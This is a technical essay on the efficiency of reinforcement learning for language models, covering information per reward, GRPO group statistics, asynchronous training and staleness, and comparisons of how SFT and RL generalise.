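The gap widens when we count the tokens each example takes. Toby Ord estimated both rates in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so next-token training can provide at most about 16 bits per token. For most of pretraining, the model already predicts text fairly well, and Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits.

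For RL, he assumed rollouts of at least 10,000 tokens, since DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 on a typical AIME problem. One pass-or-fail score per rollout then provides less than 0.0001 bits per token. For agents working on software tasks that take a person an hour or two, he guessed a million tokens per rollout, which gives less than one bit per million tokens.

Ord checked the pretraining figure against GPT-4, which he assumed had 10¹² parameters and 10¹³ tokens of training text. If each parameter holds about 30 bits, the model has room for 3 bits per token. That is probably too high, because Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained a small network on random tokens and found that it stored only about 4 bits per parameter. At that capacity, GPT-4 would have room for 0.4 bits per token, and the rate for long reasoning rollouts would still be about 4,000 times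 lower than that.

If this disadvantage stayed fixed, RL would take a lot of compute, but its progress would not slow down faster than pretraining's. However, rollouts often get longer as training goes on, as they did for R1-Zero. If their length grows in proportion to the number of rollouts so far, the total number of tokens grows with the square of that number, so 100 times as much compute produces only ten times as many scores.

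### The useful range of pass rates

A score provides at least half a bit on average only when the pass rate is between about 11 and 89 per cent. At 1 or 99 per cent, it provides 0.08 bits. RL is therefore informative mainly in this middle range, which a weak model may need a lot of training to reach. If every tenfold rise in the pass rate took the same amount of computing power, a model that started at 1 in 100,000 would need four times that amount to reach 1 in 10, and its scores would average less than half a bit throughout.

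That assumption is doubtful, because scaling laws describe how a model's loss falls with more training, and we can't infer from them how fast its pass rate on a particular task will rise. Going from 90 to 99 per cent can also take a great deal of training, but scores carry little information at that end too, so tasks with middling pass rates remain the useful ones. Self-play in games keeps the win rate in the middle automatically, because a player wins about half the time against an equal. Developers of language models instead have to choose tasks of suitable difficulty.

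GRPO makes the band narrower in practice, because a group with equal rewards gives no gradient. At a pass rate of 1 per cent, all the rollouts in a group of eight fail 92 per cent of the time (0.99⁸). Even with 64 rollouts, 53 per cent of groups would contain no success. Eight failures provide about 0.12 bits of information, but GRPO doesn't use it.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out how the size of an update depends on the mix of passes and fails. If k of a group's G rollouts are correct, GRPO's first update on that group is

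(√(k(G − k)) / G) × (average ∇log π of correct rollouts − average ∇log π of incorrect ones)

The multiplier is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of eight, it is 0.5 when four rollouts succeed, 0.33 when one does, and 0 when none or all do. A lone success gets a large advantage, but its group has a smaller multiplier than an evenly split group.

Bay and Yearick estimated how common such empty groups are using Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems that records how often a Llama model with 8 billion parameters solved each one in 64 attempts. Groups of eight attempts would give no gradient 44 per cent of the time, and groups of 64 would give none 17 per cent of the time. The model never solved 4 per cent of the problems and solved 7 per cent on every attempt.

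The DAPO algorithm discards these groups and samples more until it has enough useful ones. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, this made learning fastest but required 3.5 times as many rollouts. The simulation treated each problem as a separate one-parameter model, so practice on one problem could not help with another, though in a real model it might. Empty groups became more common as training went on, because the simulated model solved more of the problems on every attempt.

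*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that GRPO models performed worse at checkpoints where a larger share of problems had no correct rollout (correlation −0.86). This is weak evidence that problems with no correct rollout slow learning, since a worse model would have more of them anyway.

### Why a few bits can be enough

RL raised R1-Zero's accuracy on competition mathematics from 16 to 78 per cent using about 5.3 million scores, which carry at most 5.3 million bits. At 3 bits per token, next-token training provides that much in under two million tokens, roughly the length of 15 novels. By this accounting, RL should hardly have worked, because nobody would expect 15 more novels to improve a model's accuracy that much.

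The most convincing explanation is that the bits concern different things. A score concerns whether the model did the task, which is what the developer wants to improve. Most of the bits in a copied text concern its exact wording. Take the 200-token demonstration from earlier, in which the model gives every token a probability of 0.8. The whole text contains about 64 bits. Suppose that the demonstration is correct and that 10 per cent of the model's own responses to the prompt are correct too. We can then split the 64 bits exactly:

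−log₂ P(this text) = −log₂ P(correct) − log₂ P(this text, given correct)

The first part is 3.3 bits. The other 61 bits distinguish this text from the other correct responses the model might have written. SFT trains on all 64 bits in the same way.

The same split shows why counting tokens can overstate how much new information an example contains. If the model wrote the 200 tokens itself and a program confirmed the answer, SFT on that text would still have a loss of 64 bits, but the only new information would be that this response passed, which is 3.3 bits.

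Some of the other 61 bits may be useful. A demonstration can contain a better method than the model would have used, or a habit of checking that helps on later problems, as the s1 and LIMO experiments showed. A successful rollout also has many irrelevant features. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) argue that repeated sampling cancels these out, because they appear in both high-reward and low-reward rollouts.

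Ord cautions that his figures are upper limits, and a higher limit doesn't guarantee more learning. He adds that the exact wording of a hasty comment on a website is worth very little, whereas success at a task is nearly always relevant to that task. He guesses that RL's low rate of information limits the breadth of what models learn, so that they improve greatly at the mathematics and programming they practise but gain fewer unplanned abilities than they did from pretraining.

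### How little capacity RL needs

If RL provides few bits, a model should need little room to store what it learns. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025, tested this with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. This method leaves the model's original weights fixed and adds a small trainable adapter to each weight matrix W:

W′ = W + γBA

B and A are thin matrices, and γ is a constant. The number of columns in B is the adapter's rank. At rank 1, an adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million trainable parameters, compared with 8 billion in the full model.

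In RL on two sets of mathematics problems, rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as training all the weights. In SFT on larger datasets, low-rank adapters eventually fell behind full training, apparently because they ran out of capacity. One of the RL runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 rollouts each, so its scores contained at most 320,000 bits. At a common estimate of 2 bits per parameter, even the smallest adapter could hold about 6 million bits.

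Thinking Machines Lab also proves the limit. A basic policy-gradient update from one rollout is the product of ∇log π and the advantage. The first factor depends only on the model and what it wrote, so any new information about what the scorer rewards must come through the advantage. If the advantage can take B different values, it contains at most log₂ B bits, however large the model is. For a pass-or-fail score, that is one bit. A model that never succeeds always gets the same advantage, so it receives zero bits and learns nothing.

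The proof applies to policy-gradient methods. A model might learn more from a rollout under a different algorithm, such as one that trains it to predict what its tools will return. The LoRA result is indirect evidence, since it shows that a small adapter was large enough but doesn't measure how much the adapter stored.

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct through an adapter with only 13 trainable parameters (208 bits). RL raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K from 76 to 91 per cent, while SFT with an adapter of the same size reached 83 per cent. With 120 parameters, RL reached 95 per cent and SFT reached 84 per cent. The RL run produced about 90,000 rollouts, which could have supplied up to 90,000 bits at one bit each, but most of the improvement fitted into 208 bits.

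A change that small can't contain much mathematics. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training mainly had to change its style, perhaps by making its solutions longer. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen to reach the same performance, and Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. The experiments covered only mathematics, so they do not show that RL needs this little capacity when a model has to learn something new.

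### What the count leaves out

Tan and colleagues measured directly how much a model stores about its training examples. They trained the same adapter on a small Qwen model with SFT or GRPO, and planted secrets such as a fictional user's two-digit code in the training data. The code appeared only as the answer, so the model could not read it from the prompt. The model trained with SFT stored 92 per cent of the information in these codes, and the model trained with GRPO stored none. Even for codes that appeared 64 times in the data, at most ten of the 1,536 answers sampled for each code during GRPO matched it, which illustrates the 0.001 row of the table.

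On three-digit addition, where the model was already right 77 per cent of the time, the two methods reached about the same accuracy. SFT stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples, and GRPO stored about 57. GRPO's 48,000 rollouts could have provided up to 48,000 bits. These measurements exclude general skill at addition, so they don't give the total that either method learned. They show that RL can memorise answers the model often produces, and that the 48,000-bit ceiling is a poor guide to how much it will memorise.

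More feedback on each response doesn't bring a proportional gain. In *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation*, Yao, Dou and Liu (2026) used on-policy distillation to train a 1.5-billion-parameter student on 64 stored responses to one mathematics problem, with a teacher grading the first part of each. Extending the graded part from 1,024 tokens to as many as 7,168 barely improved the student's scores on competition problems.

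The student could still learn later tokens. When Yao and colleagues trained it on only one block of 1,024 tokens, the gap between student and teacher closed by about 92 per cent in that block. The gap also closed by 46 to 70 per cent in blocks that had no grades, so much of what the student learned from grades on different tokens was the same. One problem and one small student can't establish how much overlap there is in general, but they do show that a student need not learn seven times as much from seven times as many graded tokens.

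Developers can raise the limit on how much information RL gets from one attempt by giving partial credit. If a program must pass ten tests and the reward is the number it passes, the reward has 11 possible values and can provide up to log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits. The larger benefit may be that fewer groups have all-equal rewards, which give GRPO nothing to learn from. Under pass-or-fail scoring, eight failing programs would earn equal rewards, but with partial credit, if one passes six tests and the others pass two, GRPO can learn from the difference. Ord notes that a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory provide 32 bits, but he doubts that a model could use more than a few.

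The information argument holds up only for low pass rates. At a pass rate of 0.1 per cent, fewer than 1 in 100 groups of eight rollouts contain a success, and nearly all the computing power used on them is wasted. If copying demonstrations or imitating a teacher's token probabilities raises the pass rate to 20 per cent, 83 in 100 groups contain both successes and failures, so scoring them can reinforce what makes the model succeed. This supports the order most developers already use, SFT first and then RL. A model that already passes 20 per cent of the time needs SFT much less. Where nobody can write good demonstrations, easier tasks or partial credit may make RL workable instead.

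## Why must each online update wait for the one before?

Each score contains few bits of information, but developers can make up for that by scoring many rollouts at once. They can't generate all of a run's rollouts at once, though, because each update is meant to use responses from the model that the previous update produced. The updates therefore have to happen one after another, no matter how many machines a developer buys.

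### One turn of the loop

In each iteration of the online loop, sampling machines generate a batch of rollouts and a scorer grades them. Training machines then compute the gradient, update the weights (the model's parameters) and copy the new weights to the sampling machines.

Call the weights after n updates θₙ and the step size η. Then:

Rₙ = rollouts written by the model with weights θₙ

θₙ₊₁ = θₙ + η × (the gradient computed from θₙ and Rₙ)

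The next rollouts, Rₙ₊₁, must come from the weights θₙ₊₁, which don't exist until the model has finished Rₙ and the scorer has graded it.

SFT updates must also happen in order, since each one starts from the weights the last one produced. But the demonstrations don't depend on those weights, so people or other models can write them all beforehand, in parallel. Each update is also quick. When a model trains on a 32,000-token demonstration, it already has the text before every token, so it can make all 32,000 predictions in a single pass through the network. Writing a response of that length takes 32,000 passes in a row, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

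### The time that more machines can't remove

Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026) estimates how long a model with 32 billion parameters takes to write the rollouts for one update. With 64 prompts per batch, eight rollouts per prompt and 32,000 tokens per rollout, the model must write about 16 million tokens. One H100, a common data-centre GPU, produces about 1,200 tokens a second in total for a model of this size, so the batch takes about 3.7 hours on one GPU and about 28 minutes on eight.

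Adding GPUs speeds up a batch only until every rollout is being generated as fast as the hardware allows. If that limit is 50 tokens a second, one rollout takes 640 seconds, or nearly 11 minutes. About 21 GPUs running at full throughput could finish the batch in that time, and 512 GPUs with one rollout each would be no faster. A run of 1,000 strictly sequential updates would therefore take at least 7.4 days, plus time for scoring and training.

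The figure of 50 tokens a second is realistic for one H100. To write a token, the GPU has to read all the model's weights from memory. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 64 gigabytes, which an H100 can read about 50 times a second. The GPU reaches 1,200 tokens a second in total because each read can produce a token for many rollouts at once. With only a few rollouts, the GPU wastes most of its capacity.

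Developers can lower the limit by splitting the model across several GPUs, so that each reads only part of the weights, or by having a small model draft tokens for the large one to check. These techniques speed up every rollout, but the model still generates tokens in order.

They help less when the model has to wait for something else. An agent working on a software project may have to compile code, run tests or wait for an experiment to finish. If each update has to wait for a ten-hour task, 1,000 sequential updates take 10,000 hours, or about 417 days.

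### Stragglers

These floors assume that all rollouts take the same amount of time. In practice, a batch has to wait for its slowest rollout. Hugging Face notes that responses to a single prompt can range from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens.

Suppose one rollout in a hundred takes ten times as long as the others. A batch of 512 contains at least one of these slow rollouts 99.4 per cent of the time, so nearly every update takes ten times as long as a typical rollout. If each rollout has its own machine, the machines are busy only 11 per cent of the time.

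Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *AReaL*, set out to remove this idle time. Their conference slides give the example of a batch in which most prompts take ten minutes but one takes two hours, so the machines that finish early wait for an hour and 50 minutes.

Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026), in *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, measured such delays while training large open models to write software. In one run, a single rollout took 7,500 seconds, or just over two hours. In another, the system started more rollouts than it needed and dropped the unfinished ones once it had enough, discarding 60 per cent of those it started. Dropping slow rollouts saves time but changes what the model trains on, because hard problems often take longer.

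### Why larger batches help only up to a point

A developer can get more from each sequential update by using more rollouts, but only up to a point, and larger batches in SFT have the same limit. The noise in the gradient falls with the square root of the batch size, so halving it takes four times as many rollouts. Once the noise is small, the update is close to the true gradient for the current weights, and more rollouts barely change it. The developer can take a larger step, but the gradient describes only the effect of small changes, so a step that is too large can make the model worse.

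Online RL updates must also wait for one another because some of what the model needs to learn doesn't appear in its rollouts until it has learned something else. Take a task with two stages, each of which the model completes 1 per cent of the time, with a reward for each stage. In a batch of 512 rollouts, about five complete the first stage, and there is only a 5 per cent chance that any completes both. Once training has raised the success rate on the first stage to 90 per cent, about 461 rollouts in a batch of 512 reach the second stage, and four or five complete it. The original model would need a batch 90 times as large, about 46,000 rollouts, to produce as many successes. With a third stage, and the first two both raised to 90 per cent, the factor would be about 8,100. Each update can thus make the next one far more informative, and getting the same information from a single larger batch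 would take many more rollouts.

### Sampling and training at the same time

The simplest way to reduce the waiting is to make several updates from each batch of rollouts, but every update after the first then uses slightly outdated rollouts.

In asynchronous training, one set of machines generates rollouts and puts finished ones in a queue, while another set takes batches from the queue and updates the weights. Neither set has to stop while the other works, and a slow rollout delays only its own group. Hugging Face surveyed 16 open-source training libraries and found this basic design in nearly all of them.

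New weights usually arrive while the sampling machines are partway through many responses. Some libraries let these responses finish before they load the weights. Others stop them, load the weights and continue from the text written so far. The PipelineRL library changes the weights between two tokens, which interrupts generation for only a few milliseconds. A response may then contain text from several versions of the model.

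Fu and colleagues compared asynchronous training with a synchronous version of their system. All the models had already been trained to reason, and the two runs in each pair used the same number of GPUs and training steps.

| Model and test | Hours, synchronous | Hours, asynchronous | Score, synchronous | Score, asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 41.0 | 14.8 | 42.0 | 42.2 |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 57.7 | 25.4 | 63.0 | 63.1 |
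| 14B, LiveCodeBench | 48.8 | 21.9 | 56.7 | 58.1 |
| 32B, LiveCodeBench | 51.1 | 31.1 | 61.2 | 61.0 |

The asynchronous runs were 1.6 to 2.8 times as fast as the synchronous version and scored about the same. Faster synchronous systems exist, however, and the asynchronous runs were 1.5 to 2.3 times as fast as verl, a widely used library, running in synchronous mode.

Asynchronous training also leaves machines idle if rollout generation and training run at different speeds. In the coding runs that Chen and colleagues measured, the training machines spent between 30 and 74 per cent of their time waiting for rollouts. The 74 per cent came from a run whose tasks were too easy. The system discarded more than half of the groups because every rollout in them succeeded, which left no training signal for GRPO.

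### The price is staleness

Staleness is the number of updates the model has undergone between starting to write a rollout and training on it. If a rollout takes time T and the model changes every Δ seconds, then

staleness ≈ T / Δ

plus any updates that happen while the rollout waits in the queue. A rollout of 640 seconds in a system that updates every 80 seconds is eight updates old when it is finished. Its later tokens may come from newer weights, so if the system loads new weights as they arrive, the average token is only about four updates old.

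Dong, Goel and Yu (2026), in *Predicting and Controlling Staleness in Fully Asynchronous RL Training*, express this in terms of quantities that developers choose. Suppose that the system always has C rollouts in progress and uses B of them for each update. It finishes C/T rollouts a second, so an update's worth takes Δ = BT/C seconds, and T/Δ = C/B. Two corrections complete the formula for a system in which training is faster than sampling:

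staleness ≈ M × C/B + ρ

GRPO can't use a group until all its rollouts are finished, so M is the average time for the slowest rollout in a group divided by the average time for a single rollout. The ratio ρ compares sampling speed with training speed and accounts for time in the queue. In one run, C was 120, B was 240, M was 1.42 and ρ was 0.63. The formula gives a staleness of 0.71 + 0.63 = 1.34, and the measured value was 1.26.

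The average rollout length cancels out of the formula because longer rollouts take more time to generate but slow down the updates by the same factor. Dong and colleagues confirmed this with two sets of prompts whose response lengths were about equally spread out. Staleness averaged 1.98 when the mean response had 7,310 tokens and 1.85 when it had 11,290.

Long tasks therefore don't have to increase staleness, but if staleness is held constant, they slow the updates. To restore the original pace, a developer must keep more rollouts in progress, which raises C and therefore staleness. For a given T, reducing Δ always increases T/Δ.

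This gives a new floor. If the developer allows a staleness of at most s, then at most s + 1 updates can fit into the time that one rollout takes, so

Δ ≥ T / (s + 1)

With no staleness, each update takes at least T. A staleness of one can halve that minimum, and a staleness of eight can reduce it to a ninth. Fu and colleagues' measurements follow this pattern at low staleness limits. When they raised the limit from zero to one, their system's training throughput rose from 129,000 to 269,000 tokens a second. A limit of two raised it to 357,000. Removing the limit raised it only to 397,000, presumably because other parts of the system then limited throughput.

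### What stale rollouts do to training

The policy gradient is an average over responses from the current model, so stale rollouts enter it in the wrong proportions. Importance weighting corrects this. If μ is the old model that wrote the rollouts and π is the current one, then for any quantity f,

Σ μ(y) × (π(y) / μ(y)) × f(y) = Σ π(y) f(y)

So weighting each old rollout by π/μ gives the same average as if the current model had written the rollouts. One step of RL took the toy model's probabilities for A, B and C from 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 to about 0.50, 0.38 and 0.11. An old rollout of B now gets a weight of about 1.3, because the current model would write B more often, and an old rollout of A gets a weight of about 0.8.

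These weights can become extreme because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the current model makes each of 1,000 tokens just 1 per cent more probable, the response's weight is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, and that one response dominates the batch. Developers therefore usually weight each token separately and cap or discard extreme weights. This makes the update much less noisy, but the correction is no longer exact.

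Stale rollouts also interfere with GRPO's limit on how far training can push a token's probability from its old value. If the old value comes from a model eight updates ago, the limit keeps the current model close to that older version. Fu and colleagues instead measure the change from a recent version and use a separate importance weight to correct for the rollout's age. They tested this on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, whose AIME 2024 scores are in the table.

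| Largest staleness allowed | Without the correction | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.0 | – |
| 1 | 41.8 | 42.1 |
| 4 | 23.3 | 42.2 |
| 8 | 35.7 | 41.0 |
| 16 | 35.8 | 38.7 |
| No limit | 34.0 | 36.9 |

With the correction, a staleness of up to eight did little harm on this test, but without it scores fell at much lower staleness. The uncorrected model scored worse at a staleness of four than at 16, so chance differences between runs probably also affected the scores.

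The number of updates is only a rough measure of how outdated a rollout is, because a model changes more in eight large updates than in eight small ones. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the number of updates between copies of the weights and the size of each update, which the learning rate sets. They trained two small Llama models on mathematics using ordinary GRPO with no extra correction. The table shows how many updates it took for the reward to collapse, and the number was the same for both models.

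| Updates between copies | Learning rate 10 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | Stable | Stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | Stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Whether a run collapsed depended on the product of the learning rate and the interval between copies. All runs with a product of 16 × 10⁻⁷ or less stayed stable, and all those with 32 × 10⁻⁷ or more collapsed. A developer who doubles the interval must therefore roughly halve the learning rate.

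When a run did collapse, the timing depended only on the learning rate. Halving it doubled the number of updates before the collapse. An unstable run with a low learning rate can therefore improve for hundreds of updates first, which makes the problem easy to miss. Runs with Qwen3-8B, a larger model, followed the same pattern but lasted twice as long at each learning rate.

If this rule held for every system, asynchronous training would gain less than the number of updates suggests. Doubling the number of updates between copies while halving their size changes the model by about the same amount in total. The machines would be busier, but the model could still change only so much before it needed fresh rollouts. Song and colleagues chose to leave out the corrections that other teams use, so their results show where uncorrected GRPO fails, and better algorithms may let the model change more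 between rollouts.

### Newer corrections

Staleness also depends on how the system manages its queue. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, separate the updates made while the model writes a rollout from those made while the finished rollout waits in the queue. Waiting brings no benefit once the training machines are fully occupied, so their method, PACE, discards rollouts when the queue exceeds a target size.

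Choosing which rollouts to discard is harder, because a strict age limit removes long responses, since more updates happen while they are being written. In a simulation by Dong and colleagues, a maximum staleness of one update cut the mean length of the responses used for training from 1,354 tokens to 897. The model's longest response had 12,080 tokens, but the longest one used for training had 5,430. The model therefore gets too little training on problems that need long reasoning. To reduce this bias, PACE penalises a long rollout less if the current model still gives its text nearly the same probabilities as the model that wrote it did.

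Li and colleagues compared the methods on six sets of competition problems. In the version with tools, the model could run code while it reasoned.

| Training | Qwen3-8B, reasoning only | Qwen3-4B, with code tools |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 41.1% | 45.1% |
| Asynchronous, unfiltered | 36.3% | 29.2% |
| Asynchronous with PACE | 41.3% | 47.9% |

In the timing test, an update took 97 seconds with synchronous training, 26 with unfiltered asynchronous training and 28 with PACE. PACE needed 47 per cent less GPU time than synchronous training to reach the same accuracy in the first setting, a smaller saving than the difference in update times. The table reports each run's best checkpoint, chosen by its score on the test problems themselves, so all the scores are somewhat inflated and PACE's lead of 0.2 points over synchronous training means little. The drops in score for the unfiltered runs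 are much larger, especially with tools.

GRPO adds to staleness by making finished rollouts wait for the rest of their group. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) removes this wait by generating only one rollout per prompt. Without a group average, the method brings back PPO's second network to predict the reward. It also ignores any token whose probability has changed too much since the model generated it.

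In mathematics experiments, standard GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps, while the new method ran stably for about 1,000. Most of the improvement came from ignoring outdated tokens. On AIME 2025, this change alone raised GRPO's score from 84.2 to 93.5, and the full method reached 97.3. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the full method scored 29.8 per cent, compared with 27.0 for GRPO that also ignored outdated tokens. Developers used the method to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

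Weighting or ignoring single tokens leaves another error in place. The model in the earlier example solves x² − 9 = 0 by writing x² = 9 and then often forgets the solution x = −3. If the current model has since learned to finish correctly from this line, a stale rollout in which the old model forgot x = −3 still has a reward of zero and counts against the line x² = 9. The importance weight for that line reflects how often the current model writes it, but not how much more likely the current model is to finish correctly afterwards.

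*COPC* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls this advantage staleness. A weight for the whole response would correct it, but such weights are too noisy for long text. COPC instead reuses the capped token weights to adjust its estimate of how good each token was, based on what the current model would probably write next. It beat the best asynchronous alternative by about 2 points on mathematics with tools and by 2.8 points on search tasks, where most of the alternatives collapsed late in training. Its lead persisted when rollouts were 64 updates old, and its steps were 1.7 times as fast as synchronous PPO's.

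The studies therefore differ widely on how much staleness a model can tolerate, from a few updates to at least 64. They used different models, tasks and corrections, and Song and colleagues' results suggest that the learning rate also matters, so no single limit is safe for every run.

Some of the mismatch would remain even if the sampling machines always had the latest weights, because they usually run different software from the training machines. Hugging Face describes this problem in DeepSeek-V3.2, a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its parameters for each token. Small rounding differences could make the two programs activate different parameters for the same text. DeepSeek solved this by recording which parameters were active during sampling and using the same ones in training.

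### Tasks that last for days

Asynchronous training lets many rollouts overlap, but the tokens and actions within each rollout still come in order, and so do the weight updates. The model can't receive a final score for a task until the task ends. The table applies the formula Δ ≥ T/(s + 1) to a run of 1,000 updates.

| Time for one rollout | No staleness | Staleness of up to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 640 seconds | 7.4 days | 0.8 days |
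| 10 hours | 417 days | 46 days |
| 3 days | 8.2 years | 333 days |

These minimum times assume that machines are unlimited and that updates on stale rollouts improve the model as much as updates on fresh ones. According to Lambert, the RL run for Beam lasted four weeks. In that time, a developer could make at most 84 updates on three-day tasks with a staleness of eight, or nine with no staleness.

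That might be enough for some purposes. Fu and colleagues trained their 32-billion-parameter model on code for only 60 steps and raised its LiveCodeBench score from 57.4 to 61.0. With three days per rollout and a staleness of eight, 60 updates would take at least 20 days. But the model had already learned to reason, and its gain was modest. A model that has to learn a long task stage by stage would probably need more updates.

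Long tasks create another kind of staleness when they change the model's environment. Chen and colleagues ran a system that paused slow coding tasks and resumed them after the weights had changed. The new version had to continue from the old version's half-finished edits and files, a state it might never have produced itself. The final score reflected the work of both versions. Importance weights can adjust for the probability of the old version's actions, but they don't undo its edits. Chen and colleagues suspect that this contributed to the run's low success rate, but did not test it separately.

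The most direct remedy is to shorten the wait for feedback. A scorer can grade each stage of a task as the model finishes it, and the developer can then train on that stage while the model works on the next. A network that predicts the final reward could also provide early feedback, although it would first have to learn from finished tasks. Developers can also save a task partway through and start many short rollouts from that point. Hugging Face describes a method of this kind called DEEP-GRPO, but in March 2026 none of the libraries it surveyed could save the model's state as the method requires. All these approaches require judging unfinished work, and early progress can be misleading. For example, a program may pass its first tests with a design that makes the rest of the project impossible.

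Demonstrations of long tasks can be written in parallel because none depends on the others. If another model can already do a three-day task, enough copies of it could write 100,000 demonstrations in three days. After the same three days, a developer using online RL with a score only at the end of each task would just be receiving the scores for the first update.

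## Does online RL generalise better?

Developers who use online RL despite its slow loop often expect the model to generalise, meaning that it also gets better at tasks it did not train on. In an experiment published in January 2025, RL's advantage over SFT looked overwhelming. Later experiments have traced much of that advantage to the demonstrations used for SFT and to the way the comparisons were set up.

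### A card game and a walk through New York

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-Vision, an open model with 11 billion parameters, on two tasks. The first is a card game in which the model receives four cards and must write a formula that uses each card's number once and equals 24. The second is a navigation task in which the model follows written directions through city streets, choosing an action at each point. Both tasks have a text version and an image version.

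The team then changed a rule stated in the prompt. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. For the hand king, 6, 4, ace, 10 × (4 − 1) − 6 is a correct answer under the training rule but wrong under the new one, where 13 + 6 + 4 + 1 is correct. In navigation, the model trained with compass directions such as "northeast" and was tested with relative ones such as "slightly left".

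Separate tests kept the rules the same and changed the images. A model trained on black card suits was tested on red ones, and a model trained on routes in New York was tested on 18 routes in nine cities around the world.

Both methods started from the same checkpoint, which had already received some SFT. One copy was then given more SFT on short expert answers, and the other was given RL using the same amount of compute. The table gives percentage scores after each change.

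| What changed | Task | Before further training | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Cards, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Rule | Cards, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Rule | Navigation, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Rule | Navigation, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Images | Cards | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| Images | Navigation | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

RL improved every score and SFT lowered every one, but the sizes of these changes need careful reading. The navigation scores under the new rule measure accuracy per step. If errors were independent, raising that accuracy from 80.8 to 91.8 per cent would raise the chance of completing a ten-step route from about 12 to 43 per cent. In the last row, RL raised the number of completed routes from 3 to 14 out of 18, while SFT lowered it by only one. On the card game with the new rule, RL gained only 3 to 3.5 points.

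That gain also depended on the number of attempts. In the RL runs, a program flagged wrong formulas to the model and let it try again. With ten attempts, RL raised accuracy under the new rule by 6 points, but with one attempt it added only half a point.

RL also needed SFT. When Chu and colleagues ran RL directly on the base model, the model wrote long, rambling responses that the program could not extract an answer from, and every run failed. A model that had already had far too much SFT kept applying the old rule even after RL.

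To test whether better demonstrations would help, the team ran SFT on transcripts of the card game that included mistakes and the program's messages about them. The model still did badly under the new rule, so they concluded that the problem was SFT itself and not its data. But this experiment varied only the attempts in the transcripts. It kept the same rule in the prompt, and varying that rule turned out to matter.

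### From mathematics to other tasks

Giving the king a new value is a small change from the training task. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a much larger change by training models only on mathematics and testing them on other subjects.

They first compared more than 20 open reasoning models and found that gains in mathematics carried over more consistently in those trained with RL. These models differed in much more than the training method, so the team also trained Qwen3-14B-Base separately with SFT and RL on the same set of problems. For SFT, they used solutions with long reasoning written by the larger Qwen3-32B, keeping only those with correct answers. For RL, they used GRPO and rewarded correct answers. Each score below is an average of four tests.

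| Kind of test | Base model | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Science, medicine, programming and planning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Conversation, instructions and common sense | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

SFT on mathematics improved other kinds of reasoning, but less than RL did. Programming accounts for most of that difference, since SFT lowered the LiveCodeBench score from 29.7 to 21.9 while RL raised it to 40.6. The two methods differed far more on tasks that need little reasoning, where the model lost abilities it already had after SFT. When asked to write a resignation email, the SFT model filled its response with "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", as if it were working on a competition problem.

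Some of these drops probably reflect how the model's answers were graded. On HaluEval, which asks for yes-or-no judgements, the SFT model scored 2.3 per cent, while random answers would score about 50 per cent. A score near zero suggests that the grading program often found no usable answer.

The index used to compare the 20 models also has a weakness. It divides a model's average relative gain on other tasks by its average relative gain in mathematics, so a model can score highly by improving little in mathematics. Huan and colleagues' SFT model trained on short solutions scored 741 on this index for other reasoning tasks, compared with 80 for the RL model, although the RL model was better on average at both mathematics and other reasoning tasks. The controlled experiment is therefore stronger evidence than the comparison of 20 models.

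### A rule the model stopped reading

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) proposed a simple reason for SFT's failure in the card game. Every training prompt contained the same sentence about face cards. A model that follows this sentence and one that has only learned to count a king as 10 give the same answers throughout training. They therefore have the same SFT loss, so the data don't favour the model that follows the sentence.

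To test this, the team stated a new rule in the prompt but kept scoring answers by the training rule, so a model could succeed only by ignoring the prompt's rule. After SFT on bare answers, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 71 per cent of hands under the training rule and none when face cards were worth 5. It solved 68 per cent in the test with mismatched rules, so it could still play the game but was no longer following the rule in the prompt.

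The same thing happened in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. When the prompt renamed the four moves, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters went from solving 98 per cent of puzzles to none, but it solved 93 per cent in the trap. In the card game, however, this model solved only 1 per cent of hands in the trap, so its failures in that game must have had another cause.

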